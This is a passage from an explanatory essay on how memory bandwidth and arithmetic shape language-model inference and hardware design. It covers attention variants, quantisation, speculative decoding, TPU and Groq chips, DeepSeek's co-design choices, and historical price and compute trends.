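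Output tokens are priced higher than input tokens, which Pope also argued is a sign that bandwidth limits decode. This evidence is indirect, since companies can also charge more for output because customers are willing to pay more. The host has invested in Pope's company.

### Making the cache smaller

The number of key–value heads is the easiest part of the formula to reduce. In the original transformer, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. In multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer of Google proposed in 2019, each head keeps its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. A model with 32 heads then needs 1/32 as much memory for the cache.

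Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in groups of four, so the formula uses 8 key–value heads. Without sharing, its largest cache would take 69 GB instead of 17 GB.

Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google introduced the grouped version in 2023. They tested both on a large T5 model that wrote summaries. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained three models of about 7 billion parameters, each with a different kind of attention, and tested them on the MMLU exam questions.

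| Attention | Google: ROUGE-1 | Google: time per summary | DeepSeek: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.2 | 1.51 s | 45.2% |
| Grouped-query | 47.1 | 0.28 s | 41.2% |
| Multi-query | 46.6 | 0.24 s | 37.9% |

Grouped-query attention barely lowered the word-overlap scores of Google's model, but DeepSeek's model scored four points lower with it on exam questions. The tests differ in many ways, and exam questions may be more sensitive than word overlap. DeepSeek was also arguing for its own alternative, multi-head latent attention.

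Latent attention stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it with learned matrices. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, which comes to 70 KB per token, while ordinary attention with the model's 128 heads would take 4 MB. When DeepSeek tried latent attention on a model of about 250 billion parameters, the cache shrank to 4 per cent of its former size and the MMLU score rose from 57.5 to 59.0. The method needs extra arithmetic during decode, when the chip has unused arithmetic capacity.

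### Reading fewer bytes of parameters

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. A parameter in NVIDIA's 4-bit format can take only 15 values from −6 to 6, so the program groups the parameters into blocks of 16 and stores a scale for each block. Halving the number of bits halves the bytes to read. With 4-bit parameters, the billion-parameter model on the RTX 4090 could write about 1,800 tokens per second instead of 450.

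In 2024, Eldar Kurtic and colleagues measured the loss of quality from quantisation in more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models. Using an 8-bit floating-point format caused no loss. Well-tuned 8-bit integer formats reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent, and 4-bit integer parameters with 16-bit arithmetic did about as well as 8-bit integers. Developers can also quantise the KV cache, although errors there may matter more in long conversations.

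A mixture-of-experts model doesn't need to read most of its parameters for each token. Some of its layers consist of many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. For a single user, this raises the speed limit set by memory bandwidth about 18-fold.

The saving shrinks when the company serves many users. Different tokens need different experts, so processing a large batch requires reading nearly all the parameters. By Pope's rule of thumb, a chip spends equal time on arithmetic and on reading parameters when the batch size is about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, that is more than 5,000 users. The company also needs enough memory to hold all 671 billion parameters, even if it serves only one user.

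A mixture-of-experts model need not be worse than a dense model (one that uses every parameter for every token) that costs about the same to run. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token and scored 70.6 per cent on MMLU, while Meta's dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 69.9. The two models had different training data, so the architecture may not explain the whole result. Developers adopted the design largely because it lowers training costs for a given quality, but Ma and Patterson point out that it makes inference harder because it requires more memory and more communication between chips.

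### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding lets the large model check several tokens at once. A small draft model first writes, for example, four tokens. The large model then processes all four together, as in prefill, and calculates the probability it would have given each one. The program keeps the tokens before the first rejection, and the large model always adds one more.

Apart from rounding errors, the acceptance rule gives each word the same probability as if the large model had worked alone, so the method does not reduce quality. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 60 per cent and "dog" 40 per cent, while the large model gives "cat" 30 per cent and "dog" 70. The program always accepts a drafted "dog", but accepts a drafted "cat" only half the time and otherwise replaces it with "dog". "Cat" then appears 30 per cent of the time, matching the large model's probability.

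If each of the four guesses has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, a round produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.4 tokens on average. With a draft model one thirtieth the size of the large one, the round reads about 1.13 times as many bytes as an ordinary step, so the speed nearly triples. In 2023, Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported speedups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model.

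Drafted tokens in the same conversation share both the parameters and the KV cache, while tokens from different users share only the parameters. Speculative decoding therefore helps with large batches too, as long as decoding is still bandwidth-limited. On a chip that is already compute-limited, the rejected guesses waste scarce arithmetic. directedresearch's *Hardware/Model Co-Design in Modern AI* also notes that the gains vary considerably between kinds of chip.

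### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth, companies often run them on different servers. The first server processes the prompt and sends the KV cache once to the second, which writes the answer. For a 10,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, the cache is 1.3 GB and takes about 26 milliseconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Separating the two stages keeps a long prompt from delaying other users' answers.

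Chip makers have begun to design separate hardware for training and inference. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that no one had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. Three months later, Google split its TPU line into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists a peak of 12,600 TFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers for the 8t and 10,100 for the 8i. The 8i has more memory bandwidth, 8.6 TB/s against 6.5, and three times as much on-chip memory. Its ridge point is therefore about 1,170 FLOP per byte instead of 1,930, still far above the intensity of 4 at which one user decodes with 4-bit parameters.

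The table lists several recent products and their status in early December 2026. Vera Rubin NVL72 is a general-purpose rack of 72 GPUs.

| Product | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin CPX | prefill | announced in September 2025, later dropped |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | training and inference | shipped |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | decode | in production since August 2026, first cloud customer announced |
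| Google TPU 8i | inference | announced in April 2026, due to start operating later in the year |
| Google TPU 8i Max | inference with long contexts | announced in November 2026 |

NVIDIA confirmed on 17 November that the Vera Rubin rack had shipped. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the Groq 3 LPX was in full production and named the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt it. Nebius had only announced plans to deploy the machine, so it is unclear from NVIDIA's announcement whether any customer had one. In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) presented two more Google systems. The 8i Max puts two chips in one package, according to *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* (Tom's Hardware).

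### Keeping the model on the chip

The Groq 3 LPX keeps parameters in SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that other processors use for caches. NVIDIA obtained the design through a $20 billion deal with the startup Groq in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each chip has about 500 MB of SRAM and no HBM. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 GB, with a combined bandwidth of 40,000 TB/s and a peak of 315,000 TFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers.

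The rack's ridge point is about 8 FLOP per byte, compared with 563 for a B200 on 8-bit numbers. Decoding for a single user, at an intensity of 2 FLOP per byte, could in principle use a quarter of the rack's arithmetic capacity but less than half a per cent of the B200's. The rack can read its whole memory in about 3 microseconds, whereas a GPU takes about 20 milliseconds.

The weakness is capacity, since the entire rack holds less data than one B200. Tom's Hardware estimates that a model with 31 billion parameters needs about 62 chips at one byte per parameter. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3 would need more than 1,300 chips, or over five racks, without any KV cache. Ma and Patterson describe how Groq and Cerebras, two startups that relied on SRAM alone, had to add external memory after language models became too large for their chips.

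NVIDIA proposes to pair the LPX with its GPU racks, which have large HBM capacity, and describes three ways to split the work:

- The GPUs do prefill and send the KV cache to the LPX, which does all of the decoding.
- The GPUs hold the KV cache and compute attention, while the LPX computes the rest of each layer.
- The LPX runs a small draft model, and the GPUs check its guesses with the large one.

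The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested an LPX on Google's Gemma 4, a dense 31-billion-parameter model. With 100,000-token prompts, it generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second, about four times as many as the fastest public service. But the LPX was a private system handling one request at a time, while the public services were sharing their hardware among many customers. The test does not establish how many users a rack can serve or what each token costs.

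The result suggests that memory was no longer the limit. With prompts of 10,000 tokens, the median was 3,382 tokens per second, practically the same as 3,431, although the KV cache must have been smaller. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes about 290 microseconds. If all the chips could read at once, they would need less than one microsecond to read 31 GB.

Much of the remaining time probably goes to communication. To speed up a single answer, many chips have to split the same small calculation and exchange partial results, and the delay before each message starts can exceed the time saved by splitting the work. NVIDIA's software therefore schedules every message to the exact clock cycle before the program runs, and a chip sends its results in 320-byte pieces without waiting for the whole matrix. Ma and Patterson rank the delay of the links between chips as the second main problem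 of decode, after memory.

### More capacity beside the chip

Ma and Patterson also propose high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks ordinary memory. They estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for a stack of HBM4, and deliver the same 1.6 TB/s. Flash wears out with frequent writes, so it could store parameters, which don't change during inference, but not a KV cache, which grows with every token.

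Flash would help more with capacity than with bandwidth. Reading a full stack would take about 0.3 seconds, so a dense model that filled the stack could generate only about three tokens per second for one user. Flash would suit a large mixture-of-experts model better, because generating each token uses only a small part of the parameters.

Ma and Patterson suggest stacking memory directly on the arithmetic circuits to increase bandwidth, since connections could then run through the whole area of the chip instead of only along its edges. Such a stack is hard to cool, so they propose running its arithmetic units at a lower speed and voltage. The lower speed is acceptable because decode would leave a faster chip mostly idle.

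## How do hardware and algorithms shape each other?

Engineers designed Google's TPU 8i and NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX around one kind of program, a language model generating text. Researchers, in turn, tend to choose methods that run well on the chips they can get. Because engineers and researchers each adapt to the other's work, it is hard to tell how much of a method's success is due to the hardware.

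### The hardware lottery

Hooker named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades.

Her oldest example is the analytical engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837 to run any program. Nobody built it, partly because Babbage could not get parts that were precise enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas a century later, when they could use vacuum tubes developed for radio and radar.

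Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but the field took about three more decades to accept them. She attributes the delay mostly to CPUs, which work through instructions largely in sequence and fetch their data through a single channel. GPUs, which companies had developed for games and film, happened to be good at parallel arithmetic. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores.

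Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, languages that suited programs that reason with explicit rules but were awkward for writing neural networks.

Hooker thinks specialised chips make the problem worse. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which engineers had optimised for large matrix products. By her figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies design for methods that already have paying users.

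Researchers also fit their models to the memory they have. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) plotted the memory needed to train well-known networks against GPU memory capacity in *AI and Memory Wall*, and saw larger networks appear each time capacity rose. They think most researchers prefer models that fit on one chip because splitting a model across several is difficult. The plot can't show which networks people would have designed with more memory.

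Hooker concedes that this kind of question is hard to answer, since nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks were slow to test on GPUs, but that doesn't show they would have beaten convolutional networks on a chip built for them.

Hooker's account of neural networks also overstates the role of hardware. She writes that training on ordinary processors quickly exhausted memory bandwidth, but workstations around 1990 were usually limited by arithmetic speed. LeCun's 1989 network was limited by its small dataset in any case. Hooker herself says that a breakthrough needs several things to go right and that the lack of any one can prevent it. Neural networks at the time lacked large labelled datasets as well as fast chips.

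An algorithm that suits existing hardware poorly can sometimes be redesigned to fit it. Recurrent networks were a poor match for GPUs until researchers found versions whose states a GPU could compute in parallel. Because people pay for computing time, an algorithm that runs cheaply on existing chips has a practical advantage, even if another would perform better on ideal hardware.

### Google's TPU

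Google's staff had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run almost free on spare capacity. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognised their speech. The company designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months. The chip only ran trained networks, and Google bought GPUs for training.

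The chip's main part was a grid of 256 by 256 units that each multiplied and added 8-bit integers, for a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. In this design, called a systolic array, numbers enter at the edges and pass from unit to unit. Jouppi (2025) says in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the array uses each fetched number more than 100 times, which cuts the energy spent on everything but arithmetic by more than a factor of ten.

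The TPU's external memory delivered only 34 GB/s, against 160 GB/s for the NVIDIA K80 GPU that Google compared it with. Jouppi and colleagues give the TPU a ridge point of 1,350 operations per byte, counting a multiply-and-add as one operation. Counting it as two, as for the other chips, gives about 2,700, compared with 18 for the K80. The table applies the roofline formula to the six programs they measured, which represented 95 per cent of the TPUs' work. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

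| Program | Examples per batch | Operations per byte | Roofline limit | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 1 | 200 | 400 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Fully connected 2 | 168 | 336 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Recurrent 1 | 64 | 128 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Recurrent 2 | 96 | 192 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional 1 | 8 | 5,776 | 92 | 86.0 |
| Convolutional 2 | 32 | 3,500 | 92 | 14.1 |

Memory bandwidth limited the first four programs, which made up 90 per cent of the work. Convolutional networks, which reuse their weights enough to suit the chip, made up 5 per cent. The second convolutional network was slow mainly because many of its layers were too narrow to fill the grid and four others did few operations per byte read from memory.

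Larger batches would have raised the intensity of the first four programs. In 2014 some people at Google expected batches big enough to reach the TPU's peak speed, but the teams running Google's services wanted quick answers. The first program in the table had to respond within 7 milliseconds. Increasing its batch size from 200 to 250 would have raised its output by a quarter, but each answer would have taken 10 milliseconds.

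The TPU was 15 times as fast as a K80 on Google's mix of programs, even with idle arithmetic units. Limits on response time forced the K80 to use small batches, which left most of its capacity unused too.

Jouppi and colleagues then simulated other designs. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the programs three times as fast on average. Quadrupling the clock speed did almost nothing for the four bandwidth-limited programs, and a larger grid made average performance slightly worse. With the K80's type of memory, the ridge point would have fallen from 2,700 to about 500 for roughly 10 per cent more chip area. They suggest they might have built that version given more than 15 months.

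Google's second TPU, introduced in 2017, used HBM with 20 times the bandwidth of the first TPU's memory and had half as many multipliers at the same clock speed, so the ridge point fell below 70. Google split the multipliers into two 128-by-128 grids because small layers had left much of the first TPU's larger grid empty. The second TPU could also train networks, using 16-bit numbers.

Google was still designing the chip when batch normalisation appeared in early 2015. This algorithm rescales the numbers inside a network using their average and spread over the batch, and it could make training up to 14 times as fast. In response, the engineers enlarged the part of the chip that did such calculations and added a circuit for inverse square roots.

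Hardware also changed the algorithms. Google linked up to 256 of its TPU chips directly to each other. In large training runs on ordinary clusters, each machine had updated the shared parameters at its own pace, because waiting for the slowest one took too long. With fast links, all the chips could finish a step together and combine their updates before the next, and Google's tests suggested that this worked better with the same resources.

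Later TPUs also had to run existing networks without changing their results. Patterson (2021), in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, says this compatibility helps Google deploy networks quickly and leads to networks that are tuned to the TPU. A developer who has tuned a network to one generation therefore has a reason to use the next one.

### Fewer bits per number

The first TPU used 8-bit integers because arithmetic on them takes less energy and chip area. Jouppi and colleagues write that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and adding them can take a thirteenth of the energy and one thirty-eighth of the area.

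Training needs a wider range of number sizes than 8-bit integers provide. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that holds its digits. The standard 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and the older 16-bit format has 5 and 10. Google's engineers found that networks trained well with far fewer than 23 fraction bits but could fail if the exponent was too short, because very small corrections became zero. Their 16-bit format, bf16, therefore has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the fraction's length, so a bf16 multiplier is about half as big as one for the older 16-bit format. Other chip makers, including NVIDIA, adopted bf16.

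*Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study of 47 accelerators by the research institute Epoch AI, compared each chip's peak speed in narrow number formats with its speed on 32-bit numbers. A program that spends its time reading numbers from memory gains from narrow formats only because they take up fewer bytes.

| Format | Gain in arithmetic speed | Gain in numbers read per second |
|---|---|---|
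| 16-bit floating point | 8× | 2× |
| 8-bit integer | 13× | 4× |
| 4-bit integer | 18× | 8× |

The arithmetic gained more because chip makers added circuits dedicated to matrix products at the same time. The 13-fold gain from 8-bit integers equals more than eight years of progress at the rate Epoch AI found for 32-bit arithmetic.

Once a chip has those circuits, narrowing the format further speeds up arithmetic and memory reads about equally. A B200 does 2,250 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, 4,500 on 8-bit and 9,000 on 4-bit, and each step also halves the bytes to read.

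### How DeepSeek fitted a model to its chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with American export rules. The H800's bandwidth to other GPUs in the same server is 200 GB/s in each direction, compared with 450 for the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains how the company's engineers designed the model around this and other limits.

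DeepSeek used an 8-bit floating-point format for most of the matrix arithmetic in training. Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier open model of that size trained this way. The H800 GPU adds products in groups of 32 and keeps only 13 fraction bits, so if the largest product is about 1, it drops anything smaller than roughly 0.0001. An 8-bit format also covers a narrow range, so scaling a group of numbers to fit one very large value can round the others to zero.

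The engineers gave each block of numbers its own scale. A block held 128 numbers for intermediate results and 128 by 128 for weights. They also accumulated the sums in a more precise format. In tests on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, accuracy fell by less than 0.25 per cent compared with 16-bit training. But the separate scales increased traffic inside the chip, because the H800's matrix circuits cannot apply them and must pass partial results to other circuits.

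In each expert layer of DeepSeek-V3, a router sends every token to 8 of 256 experts. In the setup that Zhao and colleagues describe, DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over eight servers. A token's vector has about 7,000 numbers, or 7 KB in the 8-bit format, and each GPU's link to other servers carries about 40 GB/s in practice. If a token's eight experts are on eight different servers, sending the vector to all of them takes 1.4 microseconds, or 5.7 milliseconds per layer for 4,096 tokens.

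DeepSeek therefore changed the router so that a token's experts can be on at most four servers. Each server receives the vector once and passes it to its own GPUs over the faster internal links. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers, but the router can no longer always pick the eight experts with the highest scores. Managing the traffic also took up to 20 of each H800's 132 processors during training. Zhao and colleagues measured about 432 TFLOP/s per GPU, 44 per cent of the 16-bit peak, although much of the arithmetic was 8-bit, which could in theory run twice as fast.

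Communication also limits how fast V3 generates text. If each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, sending their vectors to nine experts (eight chosen for each token and one shared by all) and returning the results moves about 6 MB. This takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s. DeepSeek alternates two groups of tokens, with one computing while the other communicates, so a layer takes at least 242 microseconds. With 61 layers, each user gets at most 67 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues calculate a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second for NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, whose internal links carry 900 GB/s, but they had not tested this.

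DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic needed for training to about 250 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. But the design needs more memory capacity and creates traffic between servers. Latent attention keeps V3's KV cache per token to about a seventh of the Llama model's. DeepSeek also trained a small extra module to guess the token after next. The full model accepts 80 to 90 per cent of these guesses, which makes decoding 1.8 times as fast.

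One of DeepSeek's experiments comes close to the test that Hooker thought so difficult, which is to measure the quality of an idea separately from its speed. DeepSeek invented an 8-bit format, LogFMT, which stores the logarithms of numbers. On models of about 7 billion parameters, it gave better training accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats. But GPUs compute logarithms too slowly, and converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100 per cent to the communication overhead, so DeepSeek dropped it.

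Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek asked chip makers to add circuits for converting number formats, make addition more precise, and support block scaling in hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, including the B200, already do block scaling in hardware. NVIDIA announced these GPUs in March 2024, nine months before DeepSeek released V3, so its engineers had seen the problem earlier and were not responding to DeepSeek.

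### Why arithmetic outgrows bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of wires times the speed of each wire. The RTX 4090 has 384 wires to its memory, each carrying 21 billion bits per second, for a total of 1 TB/s. The B200's eight HBM stacks have 1,024 wires each. Each wire carries only about 8 billion bits per second, but there are 21 times as many, so together they carry 8 TB/s.

More wires need more room at the edge of the chip. According to Dive into Deep Learning, the number of connections that fit along the edge grows more slowly than the number of transistors, even if the chip stays the same size. Halving the size of the circuit features fits four times as many transistors in the same area, but the contacts at the edge shrink much more slowly. Enlarging the chip helps only up to a point, because the machines that print the circuits cover at most about 858 square millimetres. NVIDIA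 got round this limit in the B200 by joining two chips of nearly that size in one package, which gave it more edge for memory stacks.

Energy is the other obstacle. Dive into Deep Learning gives figures for the 45-nanometre manufacturing process, which was current around 2008. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers used 3.7 picojoules, while reading 64 bits from external memory used 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, about as much as 500 multiplications. At that energy per read, a memory system delivering the B200's 8 TB/s would use 1,300 to 2,600 watts, more than the 1,000 watts allowed for the whole B200.

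The ratio has since improved, mainly because of HBM. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (kevins981, 2021), a set of notes on a Google paper, reports that between the 45- and 7-nanometre processes, external memory became 6.3 times as energy-efficient and multipliers only 2.1 to 3.2 times. If both gains apply to the older figures, a 64-bit read now uses as much energy as roughly 170 to 250 multiplications, and the B200's memory traffic would use 200 to 400 watts. That is still a large part of the chip's power, and it leaves less for arithmetic.

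### How fast has the gap grown?

Gholami and colleagues found that over about 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold.

Epoch AI found a smaller gap. In its data, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, and memory capacity every 4 years. At these rates the ridge point would rise about 4-fold in a decade, compared with 23-fold at the rates of Gholami and colleagues. The gap is probably smaller mainly because Epoch AI measured 32-bit arithmetic throughout, which excludes the large one-off gains from narrower formats and matrix circuits.

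Neither trend predicts the latest widely used GPUs well. The H100 has a ridge point of 295 FLOP per byte. The B200 came out about two years later, so its ridge point should have been about 385 on the slower trend and 550 on the faster one, but it is 281. Compared with the H100, its arithmetic speed is 2.3 times as high and its memory bandwidth 2.4 times. A second chip in the package, more memory stacks, and an increase in power from 700 to 1,000 watts made these gains possible.

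The gap has widened again in some newer products. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture-capital firm Wing, low-precision arithmetic speed grew at least 56-fold between NVIDIA's A100 (2020) and Rubin (2026), while bandwidth grew 11-fold. The first figure probably compares a 4-bit format on Rubin with an 8-bit one on the A100. If so, the same model also takes half as many bytes on Rubin, which reduces the fivefold gap to about 2.5-fold. Bandwidth still grew much faster than in either study, whose rates would give 3- to 4-fold growth over six years.

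The balance between compute and memory bandwidth also depends on a chip's purpose. Physics makes bandwidth expensive, but designers choose how much to include. On 4-bit numbers, the B200's ridge point is 1,125 FLOP per byte, about the same as Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, and well below Google's training chip, the TPU 8t. The Groq 3 LPX gives up memory capacity to reach a far lower ridge point.

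Supply also restricts that choice. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes HBM4, the newest generation, which has 2,048 wires per stack, twice as many as before. But factories need advanced packaging to mount the stacks beside the processor, and packaging shortages have repeatedly limited accelerator production. Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90 per cent of all HBM made in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026.

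Demand from language models is now changing what companies buy. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also counts memory and the links between chips, so most of the difference probably comes from newer chips with better memory and links.

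## Does the record show an alternation?

Chip makers and their customers are paying more attention to memory, which could be the next turn of Smola's alternation. One swing that fits proves little, because almost any history of hardware contains a few. The claim is easier to test as three statements, each of which could be false:

- The scarce resource has switched between arithmetic and memory more than once.
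- Each time, the method that won used little of the scarce resource.
- The change in scarcity came before the change in method.

Smola and his co-authors chose the datasets and machines in their table, so a fair test of the alternation needs figures that other people collected for other purposes.

### Prices of memory and computing

If memory gets cheaper faster than processing power, a fixed budget buys more memory for each FLOP/s, and methods that use more memory to reduce arithmetic become more attractive. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* estimates the price of computing power from the nineteenth century to 2006, and Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018) compiles price indexes for DRAM, the chips used for main memory. The table converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates to yearly percentage falls, to match Flamm's indexes, and the last column compounds the difference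 between the two rates.

| Period | Yearly fall in price of computing | Yearly fall in price of DRAM | Relative change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–85 | 19% | 46%, then 43% | memory gained 42-fold on computing |
| 1985–95 | 52% | 25%, then 17% | computing gained about 160-fold on memory |
| 1995–2000 | 46% | 46% | almost none |
| 2000–05 | 46% | 29% | computing gained 4-fold on memory |

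The price of arithmetic relative to memory rose until around 1985 and then fell, so the swing in the textbook's table is not just a product of its chosen examples. But this is the only clear reversal in thirty years, and its timing does not fit the theory. The relative price peaked just before backpropagation made neural networks popular. By the time SVMs took over in the mid-1990s, it had been falling for a decade and was lower than in 1975.

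Part of the swing came from trade disputes that the United States and Europe had with Asian memory makers, which Flamm notes had significant effects on chip prices from 1985 to 1995. If DRAM had kept getting cheaper at its 1980–85 rate, computing would have gained about 6-fold on memory in that decade instead of 160-fold. Nordhaus could not establish when or why progress in computing slowed in the 1960s and 1970s. He also adjusts for inflation, which Flamm's indexes do not, but this changes the yearly rates by well under ten percentage points, too little to reverse the direction in either decade.

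The textbook's ratio falls a hundredfold between 1970 and 1990, but the ratio for the computers people actually bought rises. Nordhaus lists the median speed and memory of the machines in his data for each period. Using his convention that a VAX 11/780 minicomputer does a million instructions per second, the median machine did about 0.2 instructions per second for each byte of memory in the 1960s, 1 in the 1970s, 4 in the 1980s and 1990s, and 3 in 2000–06. Personal computers probably explain some of the difference. Median memory halved from 512 KB in the 1970s to 256 KB in the 1980s even though memory prices were collapsing, presumably because many buyers chose cheaper computers over bigger ones.

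Over longer periods, the answer depends on how one measures computing. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, memory became ten times cheaper every 5.1 years between 1957 and 2018, or about 90 times cheaper per decade. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that instructions per second became 60 to 100 times cheaper in a typical decade, about the same as memory, but FLOP/s became only 20 times cheaper. So neither resource became much scarcer than the other if one measures computing in instructions per second, but arithmetic became steadily scarcer relative to memory if one measures it in FLOP/s. That second trend is the opposite of what should have brought neural networks back.

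The shift that did bring them back hardly shows in prices. After 2010, the price of DRAM fell only 12 to 15 per cent a year, and the price of FLOP/s 13 to 21 per cent. The shift was in which chips researchers could easily program, and Nordhaus's data end in 2006, a year before NVIDIA released CUDA.

Ordinary memory prices are less useful for more recent periods because they measure the cost of capacity rather than bandwidth, and because accelerators use HBM. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a dataset updated monthly, has only sparse analysts' estimates for HBM because manufacturers sell it under confidential contracts.

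### How much arithmetic researchers used

Training compute, the number of FLOPs that went into a finished model, gives a separate check. If arithmetic was unusually scarce in the 1990s, growth in training compute should have slowed then and picked up later. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates training compute for 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. It divides this period into a pre-deep-learning era, a deep learning era from about 2010, and a large-scale era from late 2015, when companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time.

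Epoch AI, where several of the original researchers work, later revised the analysis in *Training compute of frontier AI models*, using three times as much data. It defines frontier models as those that were among the ten largest when they came out.

| Analysis | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | all, 1952–2009 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | regular-scale, 2010–22 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
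| Sevilla and colleagues | large-scale, 2015–22 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | all notable models, 2010–24 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | frontier, 2010–24 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | frontier, after 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |

The data show a single large change in the growth rate, around 2010, and no earlier era of fast growth. But they can't rule out a dip in the 1990s. Only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, about one every three years, so a slow decade could easily go unnoticed.

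The large-scale era is doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that separated them, and said they were not confident in the distinction. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same work, calls the three-way division one of its more speculative contributions.

Epoch AI used the larger dataset to test whether growth in training compute across all notable models had sped up, jumped or accelerated smoothly. None of these patterns fit robustly better than a single steady exponential. For frontier models, a slowdown around 2018 fit better, though its size depends on whether the data include two versions of DeepMind's Go program, which spent most of their compute on simulated games. The revised analysis still supports separate eras before and after 2010, but not the third era.

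Since 2010, training compute has also grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth to higher spending. Before 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, so researchers were mostly relying on faster computers. After 2010, they bought more computers. Arithmetic was therefore plentiful in this supposed era partly because developers chose to pay for it, and they can also choose not to. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI had usually raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but did not do so with GPT-5.

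Epoch AI's tentative explanation of the 2018 slowdown is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available. Developers could scale up training runs quickly by using more of that hardware, until runs passed about 10²² FLOPs and needed large dedicated clusters. If so, many projects before 2018 were limited by how much money and effort people were willing to risk on bigger networks, rather than by arithmetic or memory.

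### Did the methods follow the scarce resource?

The table sets four changes of method against the price and hardware evidence.

| Change of method | What the new method saved | Did relative prices favour it? | Did the hardware change come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural networks to SVMs, mid-1990s | arithmetic in training | no, arithmetic had been gaining on memory since 1985 | no |
| SVMs to neural networks, 2006–12 | memory | yes, in 1985–95 and 2000–05 | yes |
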